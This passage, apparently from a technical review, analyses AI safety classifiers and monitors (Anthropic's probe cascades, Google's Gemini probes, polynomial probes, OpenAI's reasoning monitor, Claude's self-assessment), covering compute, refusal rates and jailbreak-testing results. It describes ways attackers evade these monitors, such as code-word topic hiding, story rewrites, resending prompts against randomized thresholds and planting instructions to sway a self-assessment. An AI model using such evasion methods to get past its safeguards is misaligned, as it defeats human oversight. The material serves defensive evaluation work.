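If the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the two-stage cascade uses 0.43 units. A system with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of exchanges to that classifier uses about 0.055 units. That is about 8 times less, which matches the last step in the table (27.8 ÷ 3.5).

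The cascade accounts for only part of the earlier drop from 150 to 27.8. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone, so running that classifier on all traffic would have given a figure of about 50. The cascade reduced this by a further factor of 1.8.

These figures don't quite agree. If the classifier's compute is 50, the cascade's should be 0.43 × 50, or about 22. The two cascades in the table both imply a classifier compute of about 64 (27.8 ÷ 0.43 and 3.5 ÷ 0.055). The updated classifier would then have reduced compute by a factor of 2.3 rather than 3. Longer escalated exchanges can't explain the difference, since they would lower the first stage's share of compute to about 60%, and the paper reports 77%. The threefold figure may be rough, or may measure something slightly different.

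Most of the total saving of about 43 times comes from the probe-first cascade, which accounts for a factor of 14 to 18. The newer classifier and better engineering account for the remaining factor of 2.3 to 3. In the two-stage cascade, by contrast, the newer classifier contributed at least as much to the saving as the cascade did.

Anthropic reported in its announcement (2026) that the new system adds roughly 1% to compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic. This is consistent with the other figures, since 3.5% of the first generation's 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

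The method requires access to the guarded model's activations, so a company that accesses a model through an ordinary API can't use it. Each probe is also specific to one model. Anthropic used Sonnet 4's activations for the experiments and Sonnet 4.5's for the shadow deployment. Training a probe takes little compute, but developers have to train and test a new one for every model the system guards.

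### Fewer refusals than what?

Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. That comparison is favorable to the new system, because the team's later version of the separate prompt and reply classifiers refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about 32%. The final system also refuses more queries than the two systems before it. It would refuse about 500 in a million, compared with 360 for the two-stage cascade.

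The two figures also measure different things. The 0.38% was the increase in all refusals, including Claude's own, in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of queries that the classifiers flagged in a month of traffic. The newer figure is more reliable because it is based on far more data.

The announcement calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on "harmless queries", but the paper reports it only as the share of production queries refused. Some of the refused queries may well have been harmful, so the false positive rate is probably a little lower than 0.05%, or one in 2,000. It is probably a good deal higher for people who work in biology or chemistry, given how the probe handled scientific requests.

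### Is the final system harder to break?

The paper reports that the final system was the most robust of the four, with one high-risk vulnerability found in about 198,000 queries and 1,736 hours of attacks. The vulnerability counts are very small, so the last column below gives a rough 95% interval for each rate, assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | Rough 95% interval |
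|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

All four intervals overlap. If the final system were as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 queries would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and at most one about half the time. If it were no better than the separate classifiers, a split at least this favorable would still occur about 15% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because one participant may send thousands of closely related queries.

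There is better evidence that exchange classifiers in general improve on separate ones. The three systems that judge the reply together with the prompt had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, while the separate classifiers had 13 in 695,000. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large in favor of exchange classifiers would occur between 4% and 5% of the time. This is decent evidence if one accepts pooling three different systems after seeing the results.

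The time needed to find an attack is even less informative. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fastest attack on the final system took 30 hours, longer than the fastest attack on any of the other three. But the fastest of 13 attacks will usually be quicker than a single attack, even when the systems are equally hard to break. Attacks on the two-stage cascade took 33 hours on average.

### Changes between the rounds

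Before testing the two-stage cascade, the team also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading lists, for practice. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones, and stopped charging participants' credits for each query. The guarded model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5.

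Practice questions and larger rewards should help attackers, which makes the later results more impressive. But free queries could lower the number of vulnerabilities per query even if the system is no stronger, because people who don't pay for attempts may make more of them. The new questions could also have been easier or harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite the first generation's results to argue that the classifiers matter much more than the model they guard.

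The query counts also depend partly on the classifiers. The team counted only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. A stricter classifier refuses more queries, so more participants are counted.

The paper also changes its standard for a universal jailbreak. For the exchange classifier, it reports an attack that got half the detail of an unguarded model on all eight questions. For the two-stage cascade, it reports only that no attack got "similar" detail on all eight, which is a harder standard for an attacker to meet. For the final system, the standard is again half the detail, and no participant met it.

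### Attackers outside the bounty program

A footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. This is probably the most important result for judging the others, because the bounty program had found no attack of comparable strength in 569,000 queries. A clean bounty record is therefore weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. Government and independent testers attacked "various versions" of the system, but the paper reports no expert result for the final one.

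An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared an automated attacker with the people in Anthropic's bounty programs for biological weapons classifiers. Both attacked three generations of production classifiers with the same eight questions. Across the 24 pairs of question and classifier, the automated attacker beat the best human attempt in 23 and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The update doesn't report whether the automated attacker found a universal jailbreak, or which designs the three generations used. Still, the attacks found through a bounty program are evidently much weaker than the strongest that someone with good tools could mount.

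Anthropic also says in its announcement that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can influence the model's output more easily than its internal activations. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The 7,000 recorded attacks were not aimed at the probe, and the only round in which people attacked a probe produced the single vulnerability and the wide interval above. An earlier Anthropic study had raised the possibility that probes would be weaker under direct attack. To settle the question, researchers would have to have skilled attackers target the probe and a separate classifier under the same conditions, preferably with access to the scores.

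A model with no known universal jailbreak can still have narrower ones. In June 2026, a jailbreak of Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos model prompted a response from the US government. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that Anthropic described this jailbreak as potentially "narrow" and still said nobody had found a universal one for Mythos. The classifiers aim to stop someone who needs detailed answers to a long series of questions, so an attack that gets a single answer may not count as a failure.

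Besides these classifiers, an Anthropic safeguards report lists more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterward, and exemptions for some users whose work requires unfiltered answers. Filters also protect only the traffic they run on. Where they are off, an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, however good the probe is. In August 2026, The Next Web reported on one such gap, which Anthropic had disclosed in its own risk report, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

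## Google's probes for Gemini and polynomial probes

Google uses activation probes to spot people asking its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained many probe designs, mostly on short prompts, and tested them on prompts that were much longer, spread over several turns or disguised. Some probes that did well on short prompts missed nearly every attack in the long ones.

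Cyberattacks are hard to filter because an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older hacking benchmark but none of the 13 in a newer one. These results passed the company's early-warning threshold but not the level at which it expects severe harm. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

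### Training on short prompts, testing on long ones

The training set was small: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The team then tested the probes on several kinds of attack:

- **Long prompts** averaged over 900,000 tokens. They consisted mostly of harmless computer code, with a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.
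- **Multi-turn attacks** were synthetic conversations that began innocently and became malicious.
- **Known jailbreaks** were public tricks applied to the short attacks.
- **Rewritten attacks** were short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked into a story. A grading program checked that the model's answer was still harmful.

The harmless test prompts came from a different Google product than the harmless training prompts. The team also collected "hard negatives", which are harmless questions that sound like attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

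Some of these test sets are small. The published percentages imply only 61 harmless multi-turn conversations and about 231 long attacks. The team made 2,147 long attacks but excluded 1,711 of them because they used requests from the training data.

### Why length breaks some probes

Google's probes read a single layer halfway through the model, whereas Anthropic's reads all of them. They differ mainly in how they combine the tokens. The simplest averages the activations over the whole prompt. An attention probe uses a weighted average instead:

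score = Σ e^(q·yₜ) (v·yₜ) ÷ Σ e^(q·yₜ)

Here yₜ is a processed version of the activations at token t. The learned vector q determines how much the token counts, and v determines what it adds to the score. The full probe adds up several such averages. It can update both sums as new tokens arrive, so its computation grows only linearly with prompt length.

A weighted average can still dilute a short attack in a long prompt. If 20 harmful tokens each get about 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, they have 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.3% in a 900,000-token prompt.

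To address this, Kramár and colleagues computed the weighted average within a moving window and used the highest result. They selected this "rolling attention" probe for further experiments. The table compares it with other designs and with two Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Overall error |
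|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
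| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 2.21% |

Rolling attention reduced the share of long attacks missed from 87.9% to 3.0% without training on long prompts, although the team used some to set the threshold. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it multiplied the compute needed for training by 22.

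Taking a maximum risks more false alarms on longer prompts, which have more chances to trigger one. Some probes that used the highest-scoring token instead of a window caught every long attack, but one of them flagged 44% of harmless long prompts and another flagged 82%.

The linear probe with a moving average missed few attacks, but it flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for rolling attention. Both linear results may be too pessimistic. On other classification tasks, the team's linear probe did much worse than a standard one from earlier research, which the team blamed on training settings chosen for larger probes. The results are also weak evidence about Anthropic's linear probe, which uses far more activations.

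No probe design handled every kind of input. The rolling attention probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, a lower rate than for the same requests without a jailbreak, perhaps because the jailbreaks are easy to spot. It missed 42.5% of attacks rewritten as stories. Each of those attacks was rewritten only once, without feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could keep trying would probably evade it more often.

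Google also used AlphaEvolve, a program that has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and keeps the best versions, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. The best had an overall error of 2.53%, which is not significantly different from rolling attention's 2.64%. When the training and test data came from the same source, an ordinary attention probe did as well as any of the newer designs, so the newer designs seem to help mainly when the test data differs from the training data.

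### What the overall error means

The overall error gives much more weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic than to missed attacks, because attacks are rare. The published totals match this formula:

overall error = (50 × A + 5 × B + 2 × C) ÷ 57

A is the average false positive rate on ordinary prompts, short and long. B is the average false negative rate over the five attack sets, and C is the average false positive rate on the hard negatives.

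A detector that never flagged anything would miss every attack and still have an error of only 5 ÷ 57, or 8.8%. By this measure, the linear probe with a moving average, at 8.63%, is barely better than no detector. The weights also change how a probe behaves. When the team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, rolling attention missed 70% of the rewritten attacks.

### An earlier cascade with a probe in front

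*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) had already put a probe in front of a language model to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Neither was good enough to use alone, but the probe used about a millionth as much computation as a medium-sized language model.

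Their cascade ranks all conversations by the probe's score and sends those closest to the median to a language model. It then averages the two scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the second stage, escalating 40% of the conversations was as accurate as running that model on all of them. Averaging helped even when the language model was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

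The median is useful for finding doubtful cases only because half of the test conversations were high-stakes, which put it near the boundary between the two groups. If only 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, nearly all of the 40% closest to the median would be ordinary harmless ones. The doubtful cases would have much higher scores, so the probe would classify them alone.

### Google's cascade

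Kramár and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing their two thresholds based on the error they produce. They start by sending every prompt to the language model and sorting the prompts by probe score. They then let the probe decide prompts from both ends of the list, treating those with the lowest scores as harmless and those with the highest as attacks. At each step, they choose the end that adds less error per language model call saved.

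This gives a range of threshold pairs that use different amounts of compute. An operator whose compute budget falls between two pairs could choose randomly between them for each prompt. Kramár and colleagues advise against this for blocking misuse, because an attacker could resend a prompt until it got the more lenient pair. (SafeRoute's router, which draws its weights at random for each decision, might have the same weakness.) An operator who uses the pair with the lowest error doesn't need to randomize.

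With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the best cascade had a lower overall error than the probe or Flash alone. The paper gives the cascade's escalation rate as about 8% in two places and about 3% in another. The probe costs almost nothing compared with Flash, so by the formula c₁ + e × c₂, the cascade should cost between 3% and 8% as much as running Flash on every prompt. This assumes that escalated prompts are of average length. The escalation rate on real traffic could also be quite different, since the test data contains far more attacks than real traffic does.

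The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that they compared thresholds directly on the test data, which makes the best setting look slightly better than it is. They report only the cascade's overall error, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms and how much from fewer missed attacks.

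The pair might work well because the probe and Flash have different strengths. The rolling attention probe flagged 6.7% of the short hard negatives, compared with 14.1% for Flash, and missed fewer known jailbreaks. Flash missed about half as many of the multi-turn and rewritten attacks as the probe did. A larger second stage wouldn't necessarily add more, since Flash did better than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

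### Probes in production

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the successful deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. They don't report how many real requests these probes flag or escalate, or how often the probes are wrong. Their experiments also cover only prompts, so they don't show whether the probes could stop a reply partway through.

A newer study, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), has better evidence on both points. It describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. The probe keeps a running summary of the session and scores every token of the requests and replies. The team trained it on over a million passages, each separately labeled harmful or harmless, so that it could learn where the harm begins.

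At a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, this probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model, caught 72.7%. Alfano and colleagues also trained an attention probe similar to Google's. At the same setting, it flagged 1.62% of a separate set of harmless coding sessions, some of them a million tokens long, while their own probe flagged 0.56%. But on short, isolated requests, the attention probe caught slightly more harm (81.1%) than their own probe (78.7%). This fits Google's finding that attention works well until the text gets long.

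They also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful task still had at least one attack that got through. The attacker had never faced the probe, so these results don't show how well it would work against someone trying to evade it.

In the study's tests, a probe sharing the four processors that ran Beam reduced output by 4.8% with 64 users and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor just for the probe cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but the system then produced about 20% less text per processor. The probe does very little arithmetic, so most of the slowdown comes from scheduling and from holding back tokens until the probe has scored them.

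### A cascade inside one probe

Oldfield and colleagues also use more compute on uncertain cases, but without a second model. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts as an ordinary linear probe and adds higher-order terms only when a case is still uncertain.

The input z is a list of activations from one layer, averaged over all the tokens in the prompt. The linear probe is a weighted sum plus a constant, like Anthropic's:

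s₁ = w₀ + w · z

This treats each activation separately. It can't express a rule like "these two activations are a bad sign only when they occur together". The second-order term can, because it multiplies pairs of activations, and the third-order term multiplies groups of three. For Gemma 3 27B, which has 5,376 activations per layer, a separate weight for every pair would mean nearly 29 million weights. The team therefore uses a compressed form, in which the term of order k is

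λ₁(u₁ · z)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂ · z)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄ · z)ᵏ

Each u is a learned list of weights and each λ is a learned number, and every order has its own set of both. Raising a weighted sum of activations to the power k multiplies the activations with one another, so 64 such sums can replace millions of separate weights.

The team trains the linear probe first and freezes it, then trains the second-order term to improve on it, and so on up to the fifth order. This makes it safe to evaluate only the lower-order terms. When the team trained all the terms together in the usual way, these shortened probes were unreliable.

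After each term, the classifier converts the running total s into a probability of harm, σ(s), as Anthropic's probe does with its logit. It adds another term only while

τ < σ(s) < 1 − τ

An operator can choose any τ from 0 to 0.5. A smaller τ requires more confidence before stopping, so more prompts go on to the higher terms.

A hypothetical probe with two activations and τ = 0.1 could have a linear score of −2.5 + z₁ + z₂ and a second-order term of 2z₁z₂ − 0.4z₁² − 0.4z₂².

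| Prompt | z₁, z₂ | Linear score | Probability | Second-order term | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | −2.5 | 8% | not needed | – | – |
| B | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 96% |
| C | 3, 0 | 0.5 | 62% | −3.6 | −3.1 | 4% |

Prompt A scores below 10%, so the classifier stops immediately and labels it harmless. The linear probe can't distinguish B from C. The second-order term raises the score of B, where both activations are present, and lowers the score of C, where only one is. Both scores then fall outside the band, so the classifier stops.

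### Small gains and small savings

Oldfield and colleagues tested the classifier on harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, using activations from four models. The table gives F1 scores when the classifier uses all five orders, so it shows the most the extra terms could add.

| Model | Linear probe | Full polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 |
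| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 |

The gains range from almost nothing to 1.35 points. The full polynomial also did slightly better than ordinary neural networks of the same size on all four models. On Llama, though, a simpler probe that uses only pairs of activations beat the full polynomial, scoring 84.78.

The change of data between validation and testing affected the results much more than the extra terms did. On validation prompts from the same source as the training data, the full polynomial for Gemma had an F1 of 98.34, about nine and a half points higher than on the test set. The extra terms helped more on ToxicChat, which the team did not use for training, raising F1 from 46.3 to 57.7 and lowering the false positive rate from 12.5% to 8.0%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, both versions flagged about a third of the harmless texts, partly because the two datasets define harm differently.

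Oldfield and colleagues report that, with a suitable τ, the cascade often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. They show this in a graph and give no exact saving. For Gemma, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters and each further term adds 344,128. If 10% of prompts went through all five orders and the rest stopped after the first, the cascade would use about a tenth as many parameters per prompt as the full polynomial, but still about 27 times as many as the linear probe. The reported result is therefore possible only if very few prompts go past the first order.

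Even the full polynomial needs only about 1.4 million multiplications for a whole prompt, while Gemma, the model it monitors, needs around 27 billion for every token. Stopping early therefore saves a large share of the polynomial's computation but very little of the total. An operator might as well run all five terms every time, unless the filter has to run on very limited hardware.

### What the second stage can see

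Google's cascade sends doubtful prompts to a different model that reads the text itself, whereas every term in the polynomial cascade uses the same averaged activations from the same layer. The higher terms can correct the linear probe when the average contains the right information and the linear probe can't use it, as with prompts B and C, but they can't recover information lost in the averaging.

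Google's linear probe on averaged activations missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, while Flash, which reads the whole prompt, missed 6%. A polynomial probe that uses the same kind of average would probably also miss most of these attacks, although Oldfield and colleagues did not test this.

However, using a different model doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Flash and the model it helps to guard both belong to the Gemini family, so they may misinterpret the same rewritten attacks. Rolling attention missed 42.5% of these attacks and Flash missed 20.7%. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 9% of the attacks, and if their errors overlapped as much as possible, both would miss 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues do not report the actual overlap.

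Even the 9% would apply only if Flash checked every prompt, and neither cascade rechecks an attack that its first stage classifies as harmless with high confidence. Oldfield and colleagues suggest adding a language model as a final stage after the polynomial. That model would add new information, but only for prompts whose classification was still uncertain after all five terms.

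## Reasoning models as reviewers: OpenAI's biology monitor and Claude's self-assessment

Oldfield and colleagues only suggest using a language model as the last stage of a filter, but OpenAI already uses one to keep its chatbots from helping with biological weapons. It is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before giving a verdict, and it reads only what a simple topic filter passes to it. Anthropic has instead tried having Claude review its own conversations.

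OpenAI first deployed a reasoning monitor for its o3 and o4-mini models, released in April 2025, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. It then built a two-tier system for ChatGPT agent and reused it for GPT-5 that August.

### Two tiers and a taxonomy

OpenAI describes the system in its GPT-5 system card, a public report on the model's risks and safeguards. The first tier is a fast classifier that decides only whether content is about biology. If it is, the reasoning model decides where the response belongs in a taxonomy of biological threats and whether the user may see it. The system covers all traffic to the two main reasoning versions of GPT-5, checking the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final reply.

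The taxonomy has three main categories:

- Weaponization covers help that almost nobody needs for a legitimate purpose, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders.
- High-risk dual use covers practical help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying an agent that can replicate itself, even if the user wants to make a vaccine.
- Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that would not help anyone do the laboratory work.

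Suppose one user asks about taxes, another asks how vaccines work, and a third wants help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus. The first tier sends only the vaccine and virus questions to the reasoning model, which should allow the vaccine explanation as low-risk and block detailed help with the virus experiment. A vetted laboratory could get an exemption for the virus question, but OpenAI still blocks help with weaponization for everyone.

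### Why the first tier ignores harm

Anthropic's probe screens for harm, so it has to make a rough version of the final judgment. Detecting a topic is much easier. Attackers often lie about their purpose, for example by claiming to work on vaccines, but the lie doesn't change the topic. With a topic filter, the operator can also change which help is permitted without retraining the first tier.

The drawback is that the topic filter also escalates all the harmless biology, including homework and medical questions. Improving its accuracy can't fix this, because even a perfect topic filter would escalate every conversation about biology, not just the dangerous ones that a perfect harm filter would escalate. A topic filter therefore suits subjects that make up a small share of traffic. It probably suits cybersecurity less well, because so much ordinary programming touches on security.

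It also matters that OpenAI's topic filter only escalates to the reasoning model. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a journalist asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and Anthropic's filters handed the conversation to a weaker model. Anthropic soon fixed that case. In OpenAI's design, a question like this should add some computation and perhaps a short delay if the reasoning model clears it.

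The reasoning model still reviews only what the first tier flags, so any biology the first tier misses never reaches it. Dangerous requests may be easier than average to recognize as biology, since they tend to contain many technical terms. But an attacker who knows about the filter could try to hide the topic by replacing an organism's name with a code word or asking for the answer as a cooking recipe. Some attacks on Anthropic's first classifiers used similar methods.

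### Recall, precision and compute

The GPT-5 card repeats the test results from ChatGPT agent because OpenAI reused the same monitoring models. The GPT-5.6 results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| What OpenAI tested | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier, 2025 | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor on hard cases, 2025 | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| Whole system on biology, GPT-5.6 | 94.8% | not given |
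| Whole system on cybersecurity, GPT-5.6 | 80.6% | not given |

The first two rows report results on different tasks. The topic classifier had to separate biology from everything else, while the reasoning monitor had to separate weaponization and high-risk help from other biology. OpenAI chose the monitor's test examples for their difficulty, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high and low risk, so the monitor probably does better on ordinary traffic. It would be wrong to multiply the two recall figures and conclude that the system catches 80% of dangerous exchanges.

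The topic classifier's precision also isn't enough to estimate how much real traffic it escalates, because the false positive rate it implies depends on how much of the test set was about biology. If half the test conversations were about biology, the classifier flagged about 34% of the others, which would be far too many for a first stage. If a tenth were, it flagged about 4% of the others.

OpenAI reports in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches. That is equivalent to adding 19% to the compute used for everything else, a little less than Anthropic's early classifiers added. The figure isn't specific to biology, since OpenAI also uses its internal reasoning monitor, Safety Reasoner, for self-harm, images and video. It is also a maximum, and OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of safety compute,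 then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. The model reads the written policy along with the content, so changing the policy requires new text instead of new labeled examples. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models built in the same way, gives Safety Reasoner an F1 of 81.3% on ToxicChat. Meta's 8B guard model scored 48.5% on the same dataset in the SafeRoute tests. Some of the difference probably comes from the short policy OpenAI wrote for this test. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

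### Activation classifiers join the first tier

With GPT-5.6, in July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that read the main model's activations, much like Anthropic's and Google's probes. The two larger models, Sol and Terra, use them alongside the older topic classifiers, while the smallest, Luna, uses only the topic classifiers. The first tier now covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry, and a flag from any one classifier sends the content to the reasoning model. This makes the first tier a layered filter inside a cascade. It should miss less, and the reasoning model can clear the extra false alarms.

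For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers can also interrupt a reply. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text sent to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The reply then continues or ends. As with Anthropic's probes, each model needs its own classifiers.

The 94.8% recall on biology is hard to compare with the 2025 results because the test set was different. It mixed difficult cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. OpenAI also reports recall separately for prompts and replies, which gives some idea of how much the two checks overlap.

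| Topic | Prompts | Replies | Overall | Overall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that the system catches a conversation if it flags either the prompt or the reply, and that all three figures describe the same conversations. Under those assumptions, the prompt check adds about five percentage points to what the reply check catches alone on biology, but less than one on cybersecurity, where the two checks miss almost the same cases.

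OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two-tier design and includes a test by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore also refused nearly five times as many harmless requests. OpenAI's content filters were apparently off when SecureBio tested Sol, so the improvement can't be credited to the monitor. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best models on this test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts.

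### After a flag

If the verdict is harmful, the system blocks the response. OpenAI also scans conversations for signs that someone is trying to build a weapon, and both automated systems and biology experts review the suspicious ones. The company can ban the user, look for other accounts belonging to the same person and, in extreme cases, tell the police.

The 2026 cards also describe milder steps. OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, apply stricter blocking, cut off its access to advanced biology or suggest that the user apply for the program for vetted researchers. Developers building on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. If OpenAI has flagged one of these users, it may hold back each reply until the monitor has finished checking it.

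These steps matter because OpenAI's threat model assumes that an attacker needs repeated help with problems as they come up, rather than a single answer. A monitor that misses some answers could therefore still stop an attack if it catches one early enough and OpenAI acts on it. Someone who already has the expertise and lacks only one crucial detail would be harder to stop.

### How the monitor held up under attack

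The monitor performed well in biology tests of GPT-5. Nineteen people with biology PhDs spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks and reported 46. OpenAI judged that only three contained information useful for building a weapon, and the monitor would have blocked all three. In a larger test on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, participants submitted 277 successful jailbreaks in 28,367 attempts. OpenAI checked 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two had been misgraded.

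FAR.AI, a safety research group, spent 80 hours on the same system and found one possible way past every layer, though this method made the model's answers much worse.

Later results on cybersecurity are less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, often within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full abilities. The testers had a big advantage because they could read the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and its verdicts in real time. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected to find more like them. The biology monitor has the same design, so the early biology results now look less convincing, although recall was much higher on biology.

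The main model's own refusals are another layer, which OpenAI trains separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. These refusals can be very weak. On a set of biology attacks written to defeat earlier GPT models, Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk requests but GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8%, so Sol depended almost entirely on the monitor against attacks like these.

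### Claude reviews the conversation

OpenAI's reasoning model has to process a conversation that the main model has already processed. Anthropic's self-assessment, which Zhang and colleagues described in October 2026, avoids this repetition. After each response, Claude answers a short question about whether the conversation is safe, and that answer serves as the flag.

A language model stores intermediate results for every token it processes so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Self-assessment reuses these results, so Claude only has to process the assessment question and write a brief answer, however long the conversation is.

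The saving from self-assessment depends on the length of the conversation. For example, if the main model costs 25 times as much per token as a small guard model, and the self-assessment question and answer total 200 tokens, self-assessment would cost as much as having the guard read 5,000 tokens. That is a quarter of the guard's cost on a 20,000-token conversation, but more than its cost on a 1,000-token one. The method should help most in long sessions in which Claude writes code or uses tools.

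Self-assessment comes too late to block a streamed reply, but a flag can still lead to human review, a ban, or stricter filters for the rest of the conversation. OpenAI makes a similar tradeoff when it runs Safety Reasoner in the background to avoid delaying the user.

### What the 78% measures

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, at a false positive rate of 1%. A prompted classifier is a language model that judges text by following written instructions, without special training for the task. Self-assessment flagged 94% of the conversations that the classifier marked as high priority.

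Both percentages measure agreement with another model, not the share of real misuse caught. If the stronger classifier catches only half the attacks of some kind, self-assessment could agree with it perfectly and still miss the other half. The comparison can also understate self-assessment's accuracy. Some of the 22% it didn't flag may have been harmless conversations that the stronger classifier wrongly flagged, and some of its apparent false positives may have been real misuse.

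Agreement is the right measure, though, for deciding whether self-assessment can replace the stronger classifier or choose which conversations it reads. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million. Self-assessment would flag 780 of those and, if the 1% applies to all the others, about 9,990 more. Only about 7% of its flags would match the stronger classifier's, so Anthropic couldn't reasonably ban people based on self-assessment alone. But if the stronger classifier rechecked only the flagged conversations, it would read about 1.1% of the total and still find 78% of the conversations it would flag if it read everything.

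The 94% is encouraging evidence that most of the disagreement is over less serious cases. But the high-priority label comes from the stronger classifier, so a dangerous conversation that it misclassified would not count as high priority.

### Can a misled model judge itself?

One objection to self-assessment is that it relies on a model to report a jailbreak that has already fooled it. If a user has persuaded Claude that he is testing vaccines, that story is still in the conversation when Claude is asked the safety question, and Claude judges it with the same weights and stored results. An attacker who knows about the question could also plant an instruction telling Claude how to answer.

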